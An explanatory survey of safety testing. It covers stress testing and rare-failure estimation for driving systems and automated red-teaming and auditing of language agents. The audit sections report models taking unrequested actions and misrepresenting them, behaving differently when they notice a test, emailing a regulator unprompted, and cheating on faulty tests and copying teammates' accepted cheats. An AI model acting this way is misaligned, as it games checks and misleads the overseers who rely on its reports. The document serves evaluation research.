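Their simulated road had one lane in each direction and a speed limit of 25 miles an hour. The car started between about 26 and 44 meters from the crosswalk, and its speed and the pedestrian's position and speed also varied. Koren and Kochenderfer split each of the five starting quantities into two ranges, which made 32 combinations, and compared several search programs:

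| Search program | Combinations with a collision | Best score (closer to 0 is likelier) |
|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 21 of 32 | −145.80 |
| Earlier neural network, trained once per combination | 29 of 32 | −139.38 |
| New network, trained once per combination | 30 of 32 | −125.51 |
| New network, trained on all starting conditions, tested at the midpoints | 25 of 32 | −98.85 |
| The same network, tested throughout each range | 32 of 32 | −91.67 |

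The tree search and the programs trained once per combination started only from the midpoint of each range, but the most likely collision started elsewhere. A finer grid would help, but even three ranges per quantity would make 243 combinations. The network trained on all starting conditions avoided this problem. Even at the midpoints, the collisions it found were more likely than those the other programs found, though it found collisions in fewer combinations than the other two neural networks did. It needed about 100 rounds of training, each with at least 1,000 simulated crossings.

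A search for the most likely failure can miss others. In *Black-Box Safety Validation of Autonomous Systems*, Beard and Baheri (2022) argue that search programs based on reinforcement learning tend to find the same failures repeatedly and cover the range of possible failures poorly. Once their program settles on one path, it lowers the reward for the most decisive step on that path, which pushes the search elsewhere. They tested this only in a grid of 16 squares, so it is uncertain how well it would work on a realistic driving system.

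### Importance sampling

Neither falsification nor adaptive stress testing measures how often a system fails. One could estimate the invoice agent's failure probability, p = 10⁻⁶, by counting failures in N ordinary runs. The relative variance of that estimate, meaning its variance divided by the square of the true value, is (1 − p)/(pN). A relative error of 10% corresponds to a relative variance of 0.01, so N has to be about 100/p, or 10⁸ runs, which would cost $10 million at ten cents per run.

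Importance sampling makes failures more common and then corrects for having done so. The failure probability is the sum of p(x) over every x that ends in failure. Multiplying and dividing each term by a second distribution, q(x), leaves the sum unchanged:

P(failure) = Σ p(x) = Σ q(x) · [p(x)/q(x)], summed over every x that fails.

The right-hand side is an average that the tester can estimate by drawing runs from q, counting each failure as p(x)/q(x) and each safe run as zero. The average is correct as long as every failure that can occur under p can also occur under q.

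If a tester raises the chance of each of the three invoice conditions (a forged invoice, a silent register, a bill due today) from one in 100 to one in two, the agent fails in one run out of eight. Each failure then has a weight of 10⁻⁶ ÷ (1/8) = 8 × 10⁻⁶. With N runs, the relative variance is 7/N, so 700 runs are enough for a 10% error, and the cost falls from $10 million to $70.

But this tester already knew what triggered the failure. If they had not known that the due date mattered, and had made only the other two conditions more common, the agent would have failed once in 400 runs and the test would have needed 39,900 runs. A second fault that the tester does not suspect would be a worse problem. Suppose the agent also misdirects one payment in a million under ordinary conditions, perhaps because two suppliers have similar names. Ordinary conditions make up 97% of real invoices but only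 12.5% of the test, so this fault would appear about once in 8 million test runs, and the 700 runs would almost certainly miss it. The tester would report a failure probability of one in a million, half the true figure, with an apparent error of only 10%.

The method remains unbiased because a rare test that did catch the second fault would give an estimate thousands of times too high, offsetting the many that were too low. A company that runs only one test would therefore probably get an underestimate. Arief, Cen and colleagues (2022) warn in *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* that rare failures lead to dangerous underestimates that are extremely hard to detect.

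The ideal q would draw only failures, each in proportion to its real probability. Every weight would then equal the failure probability, so a single run would be enough to calculate it exactly. Constructing this distribution requires already knowing the failure probability, so practical methods approximate it. The cross-entropy method draws a batch of runs, keeps the most dangerous 1% to 20%, adjusts q to make similar runs more likely, and repeats. It needs a graded danger score, not just pass or fail, because the early batches may contain no failures.

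### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting divides one rare event into a series of more common ones. The tester sets a series of thresholds for the score, each closer to failure than the last, and writes the failure probability as a product:

P(failure) = P(level 1) × P(level 2 | level 1) × … × P(failure | last level before it).

For the invoice agent, the three levels could be a silent register, a silent register with a bill due today, and both of these with a forged invoice. Each has a probability of one in 100 given the one before. With N runs at a level, the relative variance of that level's estimate is (1 − 0.01)/(0.01N) = 99/N. If the three estimates are independent, the relative variance of their product is approximately the sum, 297/N. Setting this to 0.01 gives N = 29,700 runs per level, or 89,100 in all. This is about 1,100 times fewer runs than with plain sampling, and would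 cost about $9,000.

Splitting reduces the number of runs by a larger factor as failures get rarer. Adding a fourth condition with a probability of one in 100 would lower the failure probability to 10⁻⁸. Plain sampling would then need 10¹⁰ runs, while ideal splitting would need about 158,000.

The tester also needs a way to produce runs that have already reached a given level. The usual procedure starts with N random runs, sorts them by score, keeps only the most dangerous, and copies those until there are N again. It then changes each copy at random and accepts the change only if the run stays beyond the threshold. The random changes have to be consistent with p(x), so that the copies remain as typical of real conditions as any other run at that level. This resembles a fuzzer that keeps promising inputs and mutates them. The fuzzer needed about 300 runs to find one invoice failure. Splitting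 uses many more because it also measures the share of runs that survive each level, which makes it possible to estimate a probability.

The figure of 89,100 is a best case, because copies of the same few survivors resemble each other and so carry less information than independent runs. If all the survivors are heading for the same kind of failure, the procedure can miss other kinds. Its advantage over importance sampling is that the tester does not have to guess in advance what q should look like.

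### Results on driving systems

*Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha, 2019) used both techniques on OpenPilot, a commercial driver-assistance system that had covered more than 10 million miles on public highways. The system drove in simulated highway traffic with five other vehicles, and the weather, starting positions and other drivers' behavior varied between runs. Each run lasted up to 10 seconds and counted as a failure if the car came within a tenth of a second of a collision. About one run in 10,000 failed, or one every 1,250 miles.

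Splitting alone reduced the variance of their estimate by up to a factor of 10 compared with the same number of plain runs. Ideal splitting over two levels, each with a probability of one in 100, would have reduced it by a factor of 25. Plain sampling was better for events more common than one in 1,000. Norden and colleagues then trained a generative model on the failures splitting had found and used it as q for importance sampling. This reduced the variance by a factor of about 100, even counting the runs spent on splitting. They could check these results against 160,000 plain runs, but such a check would be impractical for a much rarer failure.

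Most of the failures involved direct sunlight or heavy rain. In one crash, the sun blinded the camera. The vision system correctly reported high uncertainty about the position of the car ahead, but the planning system used that information poorly and accelerated into the car. Norden and colleagues learned this from OpenPilot's debugging output, because the search found the crash but did not explain it. Some of the crashes may be artifacts of the simulation, which lacked the radar that most cars with OpenPilot have.

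*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) reduces the amount of testing much further. Feng and colleagues trained the surrounding traffic to test the car. The other vehicles mostly drive as people do in recorded traffic, but at critical moments one of them may make a dangerous maneuver, with a probability learned by a neural network. Importance weights then correct for the added dangerous maneuvers. Ordinary reinforcement learning struggles with this task because almost every moment of driving is uneventful and provides no useful information about crashes. Feng and colleagues therefore removed these moments, more than 99% of all time steps, from the training data.

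They counted how many tests each method needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30%:

| Setting | Ordinary traffic | Trained traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Two-lane highway, 400 m, simulated | 190 million | 91,000 |
| Three-lane highway, 25 km, simulated | 1.7 million | 1,800 |
| Roundabout in Germany, simulated | 8.9 million | 3,760 |
| Highway test track, real car | 25 million | 156 |
| Urban test track, real car | 21 million | 117 |

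On the test tracks, a real car drove among virtual vehicles that the researchers added to its camera images. The track figures for ordinary traffic are calculated, because driving 25 million tests on a track would be impractical. The counts also exclude the simulated driving used to train the traffic.

The 400-meter highway offers the best check on accuracy. The trained traffic caused a crash in about three tests per 1,000, compared with 1.6 per 10 million in ordinary traffic. After weighting, the rates for different types of crash agreed with those from 234 million ordinary simulations, within the precision of the experiment. In another version of the training, the traffic learned from data that it had generated itself. The resulting test underestimated the crash rate, even though the traffic caused more and more crashes during training.

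Gains vary a lot with the system and the method. Arief and colleagues trained a neural network to recognize dangerous situations and concentrated their sampling on the most likely ones. They needed 43 times fewer runs than plain sampling to reach a 10% relative error, and over 600 times fewer in an experiment on a traffic-sign classifier.

More recent work tries to reproduce the whole range of failures, whereas a conventional search might keep returning one kind. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) trains a diffusion model, a neural network that generates new examples resembling its training data, to produce several kinds of failure at an intersection from any given starting position of the traffic. According to *SPHINX* (2026), many learned driving systems still show systematic weaknesses in rare, ambiguous or adversarial traffic, so such methods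 still have many failures to find.

### Failures outside the simulated world

On April 20, 2026, an unoccupied Waymo robotaxi drove into an impassable flooded section of a road in Texas. Waymo recalled up to 3,791 vehicles, according to ABC7 News' *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road* (2026). Waymo told the American road-safety regulator, NHTSA, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that on faster roads its cars "may slow but not stop" after detecting a flooded lane. Waymo tests its software in simulation before release, so presumably its simulations either did not include such a flood or did not treat the car's response as a failure.

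Other recalls also concern unusual road features. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes cars that drove past ramp-closure signs. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles in late November 2026 because some had entered closed freeway lanes and some had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals.

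These cases show that every method in this section can find only the failures its simulator can represent. Feng and colleagues cite a scheme that divides a driving scene into six layers, and their method varies only two of them, the moving objects and the shape of the road. Floods belong to the layer for environmental conditions, and construction zones to the layer for temporary changes. A crash rate estimated to within 30% for the simulated traffic would not include crashes involving either. Norden and colleagues say of their own work that no search algorithm can correct for unrealistic graphics or unrealistic models of human behavior.

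Fixing a known failure can be difficult too. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers Waymo cars that stopped for a school bus but drove on before it retracted its stop arm. Waymo said it had fully deployed corrected software by November 17, 2025. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the correction had worked, because most reported incidents had happened after that date, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. Waymo's fleet was growing during that year, so a larger number of incidents does not by itself prove that the correction had no effect, but it suggests that some triggers remained.

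### What carries over to language agents

*Algorithms for Validation*, a textbook by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues that MIT Press scheduled for November 2026, presents falsification and failure-probability estimation as general methods for decision-making systems, including those in finance and healthcare. The derivations of importance sampling and splitting hold for any system that a tester can run repeatedly, and researchers have begun to adapt both to language models. But language agents usually lack ready-made equivalents of the physical simulator, measured traffic distribution and numerical distance to collision that are available for driving.

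The driving simulator is the easiest part to replace. An invoice agent works entirely through software, so a tester can give it a copy of the real payment system with no real money in it. That copy may be more faithful than any simulation of rain on a camera lens. The people who write to the agent are harder to simulate, because nothing limits what an email can contain the way physics limits how fast a pedestrian can change direction. Many search methods also need to replay a run exactly, but a language model's output is partly random, so the tester has to hold that randomness fixed or treat it as another disturbance.

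Measuring the distribution is harder. The company could learn from its records how often the register fails and how many bills arrive on their due date. The records would be a poor guide to forged invoices, because fraudsters, unlike pedestrians, adapt their methods to the defenses they face. A language model can assign a probability to any email, but this measures how typical the wording is rather than how often the company receives such an email. Adaptive stress testing with these probabilities would also tend to favor short emails, since each additional word lowers the probability. Falsification avoids the problem because it needs no distribution, but it can't establish how much a failure matters.

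The lack of a distance to failure is probably the most serious obstacle. A payment to an account number with one wrong digit loses the money just as completely as one with every digit wrong, so it isn't a useful near miss. Small changes to the input can also have unpredictable effects. Moving a pedestrian by ten centimeters usually changes the outcome slightly, while adding "not" to an email can reverse its meaning. A tester could ask another language model to grade how close the agent came to breaking a rule, but a search would then exploit any errors in the grades, much as it exploits a pedestrian standing next to a parked car.

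A technique from autonomous driving may avoid part of this difficulty. Corso and colleagues describe testers who study earlier versions of a system, which fail more often but in related ways, and use those failures to predict which situations will be dangerous for the final version. Developers could try the same with language models, which also pass through many versions in training. This would work only if the final model's failures resemble the earlier ones, and a fault introduced late in training would have no earlier examples.

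If an agent keeps detailed logs, the tester can use logged events as levels. The invoice agent's log can record that the register timed out and that the agent then paid without a completed check. These events are the two intermediate levels that splitting needs. If the log omits the unchecked payment, the tester has to treat the due date and the forgery as a single step with a probability of one in 10,000. With runs divided equally among the levels, an estimate with 10% relative error then takes about 2 million runs instead of about 90,000.

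## Generating adversarial environments for AI agents

The invoice agent's failure depends on both its input, the forged invoice, and the situation in which the agent reads it, including the silent register and the due date. To find such failures, a tester has to search over whole situations. Researchers first did this for agents trained by reinforcement learning, which learn by trial and error to earn a reward. For language agents, they now use other language models to write the situations.

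### Learning from weaker versions of an agent

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, studied a simulated humanoid that fell about once in 110,000 attempts. Each attempt was recorded only as a fall or no fall, so the search had no near misses to guide it. They trained a neural network on records from earlier in the agent's training, when it fell far more often, to predict from the humanoid's starting posture how likely it was to fall. They then drew many postures at random, ran the fully trained agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until it fell.

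For the median agent, the search took 33 attempts to find a fall. Random testing would have needed more than 300,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing one, which is more than the agent had used in training. Uesato and colleagues report a median reduction in attempts by a factor of 3,100 for the humanoid and 198 for a simulated racing car, where the starting condition was the shape of the track. Including the time to train the predictor, the search was 61 times faster than random testing for the humanoid and 27 times faster for the car.

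They also used the predictor for importance sampling, to estimate how often the agent fails. The tester controls only the starting condition x, so the agent fails from x with some probability f(x), usually strictly between 0 and 1. The estimate has the lowest variance when the tester draws x in proportion to p(x)√f(x), where p(x) is the original distribution of starting conditions. Relative to p(x), a start that fails a quarter of the time is therefore weighted half as heavily as one that always fails. Estimating the failure probability to within a factor of three took 34 times fewer attempts than plain sampling for the humanoid and 14 times fewer for the car. The reduction is smaller than in the search for a single failure because a good estimate has to cover every kind of failure.

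The method works only if the early failures resemble the later ones. Uesato and colleagues also tried a cruder version, in which they reran the finished agents from the exact starting conditions that had caused failures in training. This was often much faster than random testing, but it found no failures for one humanoid, because the agent had learned to handle those starting postures while remaining vulnerable to others.

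### Hard environments that an agent can still solve

Uesato and colleagues selected from situations produced by a fixed generator. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, trained a program to build the situations itself. They wanted better training material, but they had to solve a problem that also arises in testing, which is that a program rewarded whenever the agent fails will build impossible environments, such as a maze with no route to the goal. Placing walls at random has the opposite problem, because it seldom produces anything that resembles a maze.

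Their method, PAIRED, adds a second agent that attempts the same maze. The builder's reward is the regret:

regret = (reward of the second agent) − (reward of the agent in training).

If reaching the goal is worth 1, an impossible maze gives a regret of 0 − 0 = 0, and a maze that only the second agent solves gives 1 − 0 = 1. The builder therefore looks for mazes that are difficult but solvable, and has to make them harder as the first agent improves.

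The same distinction matters for payments. A fraudster who controlled the register as well as the inbox could make a false account look genuine to any agent. A test generator rewarded for every misdirected payment might produce this case repeatedly, but one rewarded for regret would receive no reward for it, because a more careful agent would lose the money too. The case reveals no fault in the agent, although the company would still want to secure its register.

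Neither method transfers directly to language agents. Both experiments used environments that a short list of numbers could describe, and agents that could make hundreds of thousands of attempts with little computation. An office agent's environment consists of emails, files and the output of tools, so testers turned to language models to write it.

### An auditor that plays the user and the tools

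Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool for testing language models in simulated scenarios, in October 2025. The latest version, 3.0, came out in May 2026, when Anthropic handed development to the nonprofit Meridian Labs (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). A tester writes a seed instruction, a short description of what to test, and a language model called the auditor turns it into a scenario. According to Anthropic, the auditor can write the target model's standing instructions, invent tools for it, send it messages as the user, and make up the results of its tool calls. The auditor can also roll the conversation back to an earlier point and try something else. A judge model then scores the transcript for several kinds of bad behavior.

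For the invoice agent, the seed might be "see whether the agent pays without confirming the account". The auditor could write an email from a supplier with new bank details and invent a tool for querying the register. When the agent calls the tool, the auditor could return a timeout. If the agent waits, the auditor could roll back, change the due date to today, and continue. In a few turns, it would have created a combination of conditions that occurs once in a million ordinary invoices. This may not succeed, because it depends on the auditor guessing that deadlines matter. But a language model can make such guesses from general knowledge, whereas a fuzzer has to find each condition by chance.

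In Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), two auditors each ran 181 seeds on every target, and three judges scored the resulting 362 transcripts per target. The audits found that Grok 4 tended to take actions nobody had requested and then misrepresent them when questioned. Anthropic warns that the scores are useful mainly for comparing models, because their absolute size depends on the largely arbitrary number of seeds that invite each behavior. Petri is therefore useful for falsification but does not estimate a failure probability.

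Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute uses it to study whether models would sabotage AI research. Anthropic lists three main changes in version 3.0: testers can modify the auditor and the target separately, run a companion tool called Bloom that examines one behavior in depth, and use an add-on called Dish that makes the setting more realistic.

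### Scenarios that look like tests

Such audits take place in an invented office, so a model's behavior in them may not match its behavior in a real one. The auditor may write an implausible email or return contradictory tool results, and a model that recognizes a test may behave differently. Anthropic distinguishes these avoidable flaws from cues that are part of the task. For example, a scenario about resisting shutdown has to include a threat of shutdown, even if that is unusual in real work.

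In Petri 2.0, Anthropic rewrote the seeds to add concrete detail and introduced a classifier that sends implausible auditor messages back for revision. Together these changes produced a median drop of 47.3% in the rate at which Claude models remarked that they were being tested, compared with 37.2% for the classifier alone and 21.7% for the new seeds alone. The update also led some models to take fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. Anthropic thinks this is likely because the opportunities for misbehavior had become so inconspicuous that the models missed them.

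A model can notice a test without mentioning it, so Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, used a stricter measure. They showed a judge model one transcript from an audit and one from real use, and asked which was which. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge mistakes the audit for real use, so it would be about 50% if the judge couldn't tell them apart. Standard Petri audits of coding agents scored 4.6%. The rate rose to 32.8% when the auditor could copy from real system prompts (an agent's standing instructions), tool definitions and codebases.

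Borrowed materials helped much less when the task was strange. In a scenario about resisting shutdown, the win rate stayed near zero. A more detailed seed raised it to 15.0%, and adding the real materials raised it only to 19.3%. Kissane and colleagues also compared real conversations with one another and found that the judge rated the harmful ones as less realistic. This limits what better staging can achieve, because a genuine dangerous request can look like a test.

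Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, tried two further remedies. In the first, critique refinement, the auditor drafts its next move and a copy of the target model criticizes anything that looks staged. The auditor revises the draft, and another copy of the target picks the more convincing version. In the full procedure, four drafts each go through two rounds of this at every turn. The second remedy is Dish, which runs the target inside the software that coding agents really use, such as Claude Code, with its real system prompt and tools. The realism win rates were as follows:

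| Target model | Standard audit | With critique refinement | Standard coding audit | With Dish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 9% | 21% |
| Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 0.1% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 1% | 3% |

Critique refinement helped every model, but all the figures remain far below 50%, and the gains from Dish were statistically significant only for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. Making audits more realistic also made them follow their seeds less closely. With GPT-5.5, the score for this fell from 0.88 to 0.73. When Ahlqvist and colleagues used a similar amount of computing power on longer audits, with 235 turns instead of 30, the worst branch of each audit contained more concerning behavior than critique refinement produced, though it was less realistic. A tester who only wants to find as many failures as possible in current models may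 do better using the computing power for more attempts.

More realistic audits do not always find more misbehavior. Kissane and colleagues found no significant change in how often Sonnet 4.5 cheated on coding tasks. Ahlqvist and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 behaved better in realistic audits and Sonnet 4.6 behaved worse. Much of GPT-5.5's concerning behavior in standard audits consisted of drastic steps such as emailing a regulator, usually after the auditor had set up blatant wrongdoing and left it nobody else to tell. Realistic audits rarely contained that combination, and GPT-5.5 raised its concerns internally instead. Sonnet 4.6 refused the standard auditor's openly harmful requests, but often went along when the same kind of harm was part of routine work. This matters for a company testing the invoice agent, because forged invoices arrive among ordinary ones.

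### Investigators trained to find prompts

Petri's auditor relies on general knowledge and on what it learns during one audit. Another approach is to train a model specifically to elicit bad behavior. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (Li, Chowdhury et al., 2025), by a team that included researchers at the nonprofit lab Transluce, describes how to train such a model in two stages. The model first learns to take a response and produce a prompt that might have caused it. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for prompts that make the chosen behavior more likely.

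Reinforcement learning struggles when the behavior is very rare, because nearly every prompt earns nothing. Transluce's talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* describes a way around this, which uses a second model, called a proposal model, to produce examples of the behavior. The tester then calculates how likely the target would have been to write them. In its simplest form, for a behavior that is either present or absent, a bound of this kind is

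log P(behavior | x) ≥ the average of [log p(y | x) − log q(y | x)],

where x is the prompt, y is a response showing the behavior, p is the target's probability of giving that response, and q is the proposal model's probability of suggesting it. The average is over responses drawn from q. The inequality follows from the importance-sampling identity, because the logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms.

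Suppose exactly two responses to a prompt would show the behavior, and the target gives each with a probability of one in a million, so the true probability of the behavior is two in a million. If the proposal model suggests each response half the time, the bound is log(10⁻⁶/0.5), which is the log of the true probability. If it always suggests the same one, the bound is log(10⁻⁶), the log of half the true probability. A poor proposal model therefore makes the behavior look rarer than it is, but never more common.

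This supplies the measure of distance to failure that language agents otherwise lack. A prompt that raises the probability of a bad response from one in a billion to one in a million gets a better score, even though a tester who sampled a hundred responses to each prompt would see no difference. However, the tester needs the probabilities that the target model assigns to text another model wrote. Transluce's profile in 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* describes experiments on open-weight models, including Llama and Qwen. The profile calls the measure the propensity bound. It covers how often and how strongly a model's responses meet a criterion written in plain language, and Transluce trains its investigators to find realistic prompts that elicit such responses.

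The bound applies to one prompt at a time and does not measure how often users will write that prompt. If the behavior depends on the exact wording, users may never write the prompt that triggers it.

### Searching over categories of ordinary requests

*Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (Rahn, Qi and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by searching for categories of requests instead of individual ones. A category is a short description such as "The query is in Chinese. The query asks about family roles." If many different requests in a category lead to bad responses, those responses depend less on exact wording, and real users are more likely to encounter them.

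Rahn and colleagues collected 1.4 million real user queries and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet describe each by ten attributes, covering its topic, tone, style and format. They used these data to train one model to generate plausible categories and another to write realistic queries within a category. They also trained a reward model for each of 12 principles, such as "The assistant should not be sexist", to score how badly a response breaks that principle. A category's score is the average over 16 queries. An optional filter gives the minimum score to queries that openly ask for bad behavior, which steers the search toward innocent requests.

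Rahn and colleagues propose two search algorithms. Category-level reinforcement learning trains the category generator to make high-scoring categories more likely. It does not change the query writer, so the queries stay natural even as the categories become more dangerous. Query-category iteration involves no training. It keeps the five worst query-response pairs found so far, asks Claude 3.7 Sonnet what the queries have in common, and uses the answer as a new category. The algorithm then tests queries that have only some of the category's attributes, which helps identify the attributes that cause the problem. It also tests queries from random categories, then updates its list of the worst five pairs.

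They compared both algorithms with random sampling of categories, allowing each method 102,400 queries to the target. At 16 queries per category, that is enough for random sampling to try 6,400 categories. The table gives the score of the best category each method found for two of the models, where a higher score means worse behavior:

| Model and principle | Random sampling | Reinforcement learning | Query-category iteration |
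|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, AI supremacy | 2.87 | 11.7 | 10.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, illegal activity | −2.25 | 3.21 | 1.58 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, religious discrimination | −0.90 | 4.84 | 5.32 |
| GPT-4.1-Mini, AI supremacy | 1.46 | 10.9 | 10.1 |
| GPT-4.1-Mini, illegal activity | −1.63 | 2.40 | 2.13 |
| GPT-4.1-Mini, religious discrimination | −1.71 | 2.57 | 2.82 |

Scores can be compared only within a principle. The reward model's scale is logarithmic, so a difference of d means odds of e^d to 1 that the judge that labeled its training data would consider the higher-scoring response worse. For GPT-4.1-Mini and illegal activity, reinforcement learning beat random sampling by 4.03 points, or odds of about 56 to 1. Both algorithms also beat random sampling on Gemma and Qwen models for the same three principles, and on Llama for all 12. Query-category iteration improved faster at first, which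 makes it the better choice when few queries can be run.

Rahn and colleagues tested seven models in all. For the three from Anthropic (Claude 3.5 Haiku, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.1), they give examples but no comparison with random sampling. When asked for brief, numbered business ideas in the "grey market" for cars, which is unofficial but legal, Opus 4.1 suggested staging accidents for insurance money and giving stolen cars the identities of legitimate ones. Asked for an essay about the Spring Festival, Sonnet 4 wrote about its own childhood in China. GPT-4.1-Mini recommended homemade blades and lockpicks to people who asked for prison survival items. Rahn and colleagues found that such failures often depend on a combination of topic, language and format. For example, questions about future technology were much more likely to produce predictions that AI will rule if they were in Chinese and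 asked for a list.

These categories describe a trigger in words that a developer can act on, for instance by adding training examples of the same kind. But they cover only the opening message of a conversation. A category could specify an invoice with new bank details that is due today, but not that the register later fails to respond. This method would therefore miss the invoice agent's fault unless someone extended it to cover tool results.

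### When the judge is wrong

Every method for language agents described so far uses a model to judge whether behavior is bad, and a search tends to find responses that the model misjudges. Even if the model is seldom wrong, the highest-scoring of 100,000 responses may well be one of its errors.

This doubt applies to the comparison by Rahn and colleagues, because it uses the reward model's own scores. Some of the published examples suggest that the search found real problems, since staging accidents for insurance money is plainly illegal, but others are debatable. Llama predicted that AI would rule humanity in the 24th century, which is not obviously the same as advocating it. One of the three published responses about prison survival recommended only things like mental resilience and trustworthy relationships.

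One remedy is to have the judge score fewer qualities at a time. Ahlqvist and colleagues hand-labeled 65 transcripts for signs that the target had recognized a test, and compared several judges with those labels. A judge that scored only this quality agreed with the labels better than Petri's default judge, which scores every quality in a single pass. The researchers adopted the narrower judge for this measure, but acknowledge that they did not check their other scores against human labels. Another remedy is to combine judges, as Petri 2.0 did with models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. This guards against one model's quirks but not against mistakes that all the models make.

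Testers can also choose tasks in which a program can check most of the answer. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) wrote a program to detect cheating in computer code and had language models review everything it flagged, without knowing the experimental conditions. The reviewers upheld 78% of the flags in the first experiment and, after Vaid revised the program, at least 99.4% in each of the next six. The reviewers also checked a random tenth of the unflagged submissions for missed cheating. These figures measure the program's agreement with language models rather than with people, but the narrow definition of cheating left the reviewers little room to disagree.

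### Other agents as part of the environment

Vaid used this detector to study the behavior of other agents as part of an agent's environment, which single-agent tests leave out. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade writing code to satisfy particular tests and told agents to report any task they could not complete. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway. Vaid collected 20,111 submissions across 17 experiments, most of them from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

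When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then placed agents in teams with a shared file that showed what teammates had submitted and whether the system had accepted it. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The effect varied between models. GPT-4.1 cheated in 9% of cases without an accepted cheat in view and in 86% with one, while the rate for GPT-5.6 Terra rose less, from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

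Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated anyway. A warning from an honest teammate worked well when the cheat had no label, with 20% of agents cheating afterward, but 82% cheated despite the warning when the system had already accepted the cheat. In networks of 256 agents with no labels on any work, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

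These tasks made cheating unusually tempting, because honest work could never pass. They were also all programming problems, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem. Evidence from real incidents is also uncertain. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses OpenAI agents that used exploits other agents had suggested on a message board. Bad behavior seems to have spread among them, but they probably would not have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat.

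Even so, the experiments show that testing an agent alone can badly underestimate how badly it will behave in a team. A tester of the invoice agent could add a shared log showing that another agent paid a bill while the register was down and that the system marked the payment as successful. If the log led the invoice agent to skip its own check, the failure might no longer require a bill due the same day, which would make it a hundred times more common.

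Vaid's results don't establish why the agents copied the cheat. The accepted label may have worked as permission, or the teammate's code may have shown them how to pass. Removing or reversing the label reduced copying, which favors permission, but most agents copied even a cheat marked as rejected, which suggests that seeing the method mattered too. Vaid also measured how strongly a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, showed a pattern of internal activity associated with being told that cheating is allowed. On a scale from 0 (working alone) to 1 (told that cheating was permitted), the model scored 0.49 after seeing an accepted cheat and 0.35 after seeing the same cheat without a label. The margins of error overlap, so this is only weak evidence that the label acted as permission.

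## Reading and changing a model's internal states

Vaid could not tell from the agents' submissions why they copied a teammate's cheat, and so measured a pattern of activity inside a small model. Some auditing tools detect what information a model's activations contain. Others change the activations during a run to test whether the behavior changes too. Auditors need both kinds because a model computes a great deal that has no effect on what it does next.

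A language model splits text into tokens and, for each token, keeps a list of several thousand numbers called the residual stream. Each layer reads this list and adds its output to the numbers. After the last layer, the model multiplies the list by a fixed grid of weights, the unembedding matrix, to score every token in its vocabulary as a possible next token. Below, h is the list for one token at one layer. It is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and most of the tools search for directions in that space that correspond to concepts.

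### Probes

A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes h as its input. To build one for the invoice agent, an auditor might record activations on 500 invoices that announce new bank details and 500 that do not, and then fit weights w and a constant b so that

P(changed details) = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ),

is close to 1 for the first group and close to 0 for the second. The output is a probability, and computing it costs almost nothing, so the company could run the probe on every invoice.

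A probe finds whatever separates the two groups of examples. If every invoice with new details also contained an apology for the inconvenience, the probe might detect apologies instead. The auditor has to test it on examples that have only one of these features, such as an apology for a late delivery with no new details. False alarms are a problem for probes as well as oracles. If one in every 100 invoices were forged, and a probe classified 99% of both forged and genuine invoices correctly, half of its alarms would be false.

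A more basic worry is that such tools can appear to work where there is nothing to find. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from an experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and a standard analysis appeared to show activity related to emotion. The paper describes similar results in AI, where probes and several other tools have produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which had learned nothing. A sensible control is to run the same analysis on a random network and compare the results.

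### Lenses

The logit lens needs no labeled examples. It takes h from a middle layer and applies the model's final step to it at once:

logit lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(h)),

where W is the unembedding matrix, norm rescales the list, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. As Hugging Face's *J-Space* explains, this gives the token the model would produce if all the later layers added nothing. The output is a ranked list of words, which the auditor can follow from layer to layer.

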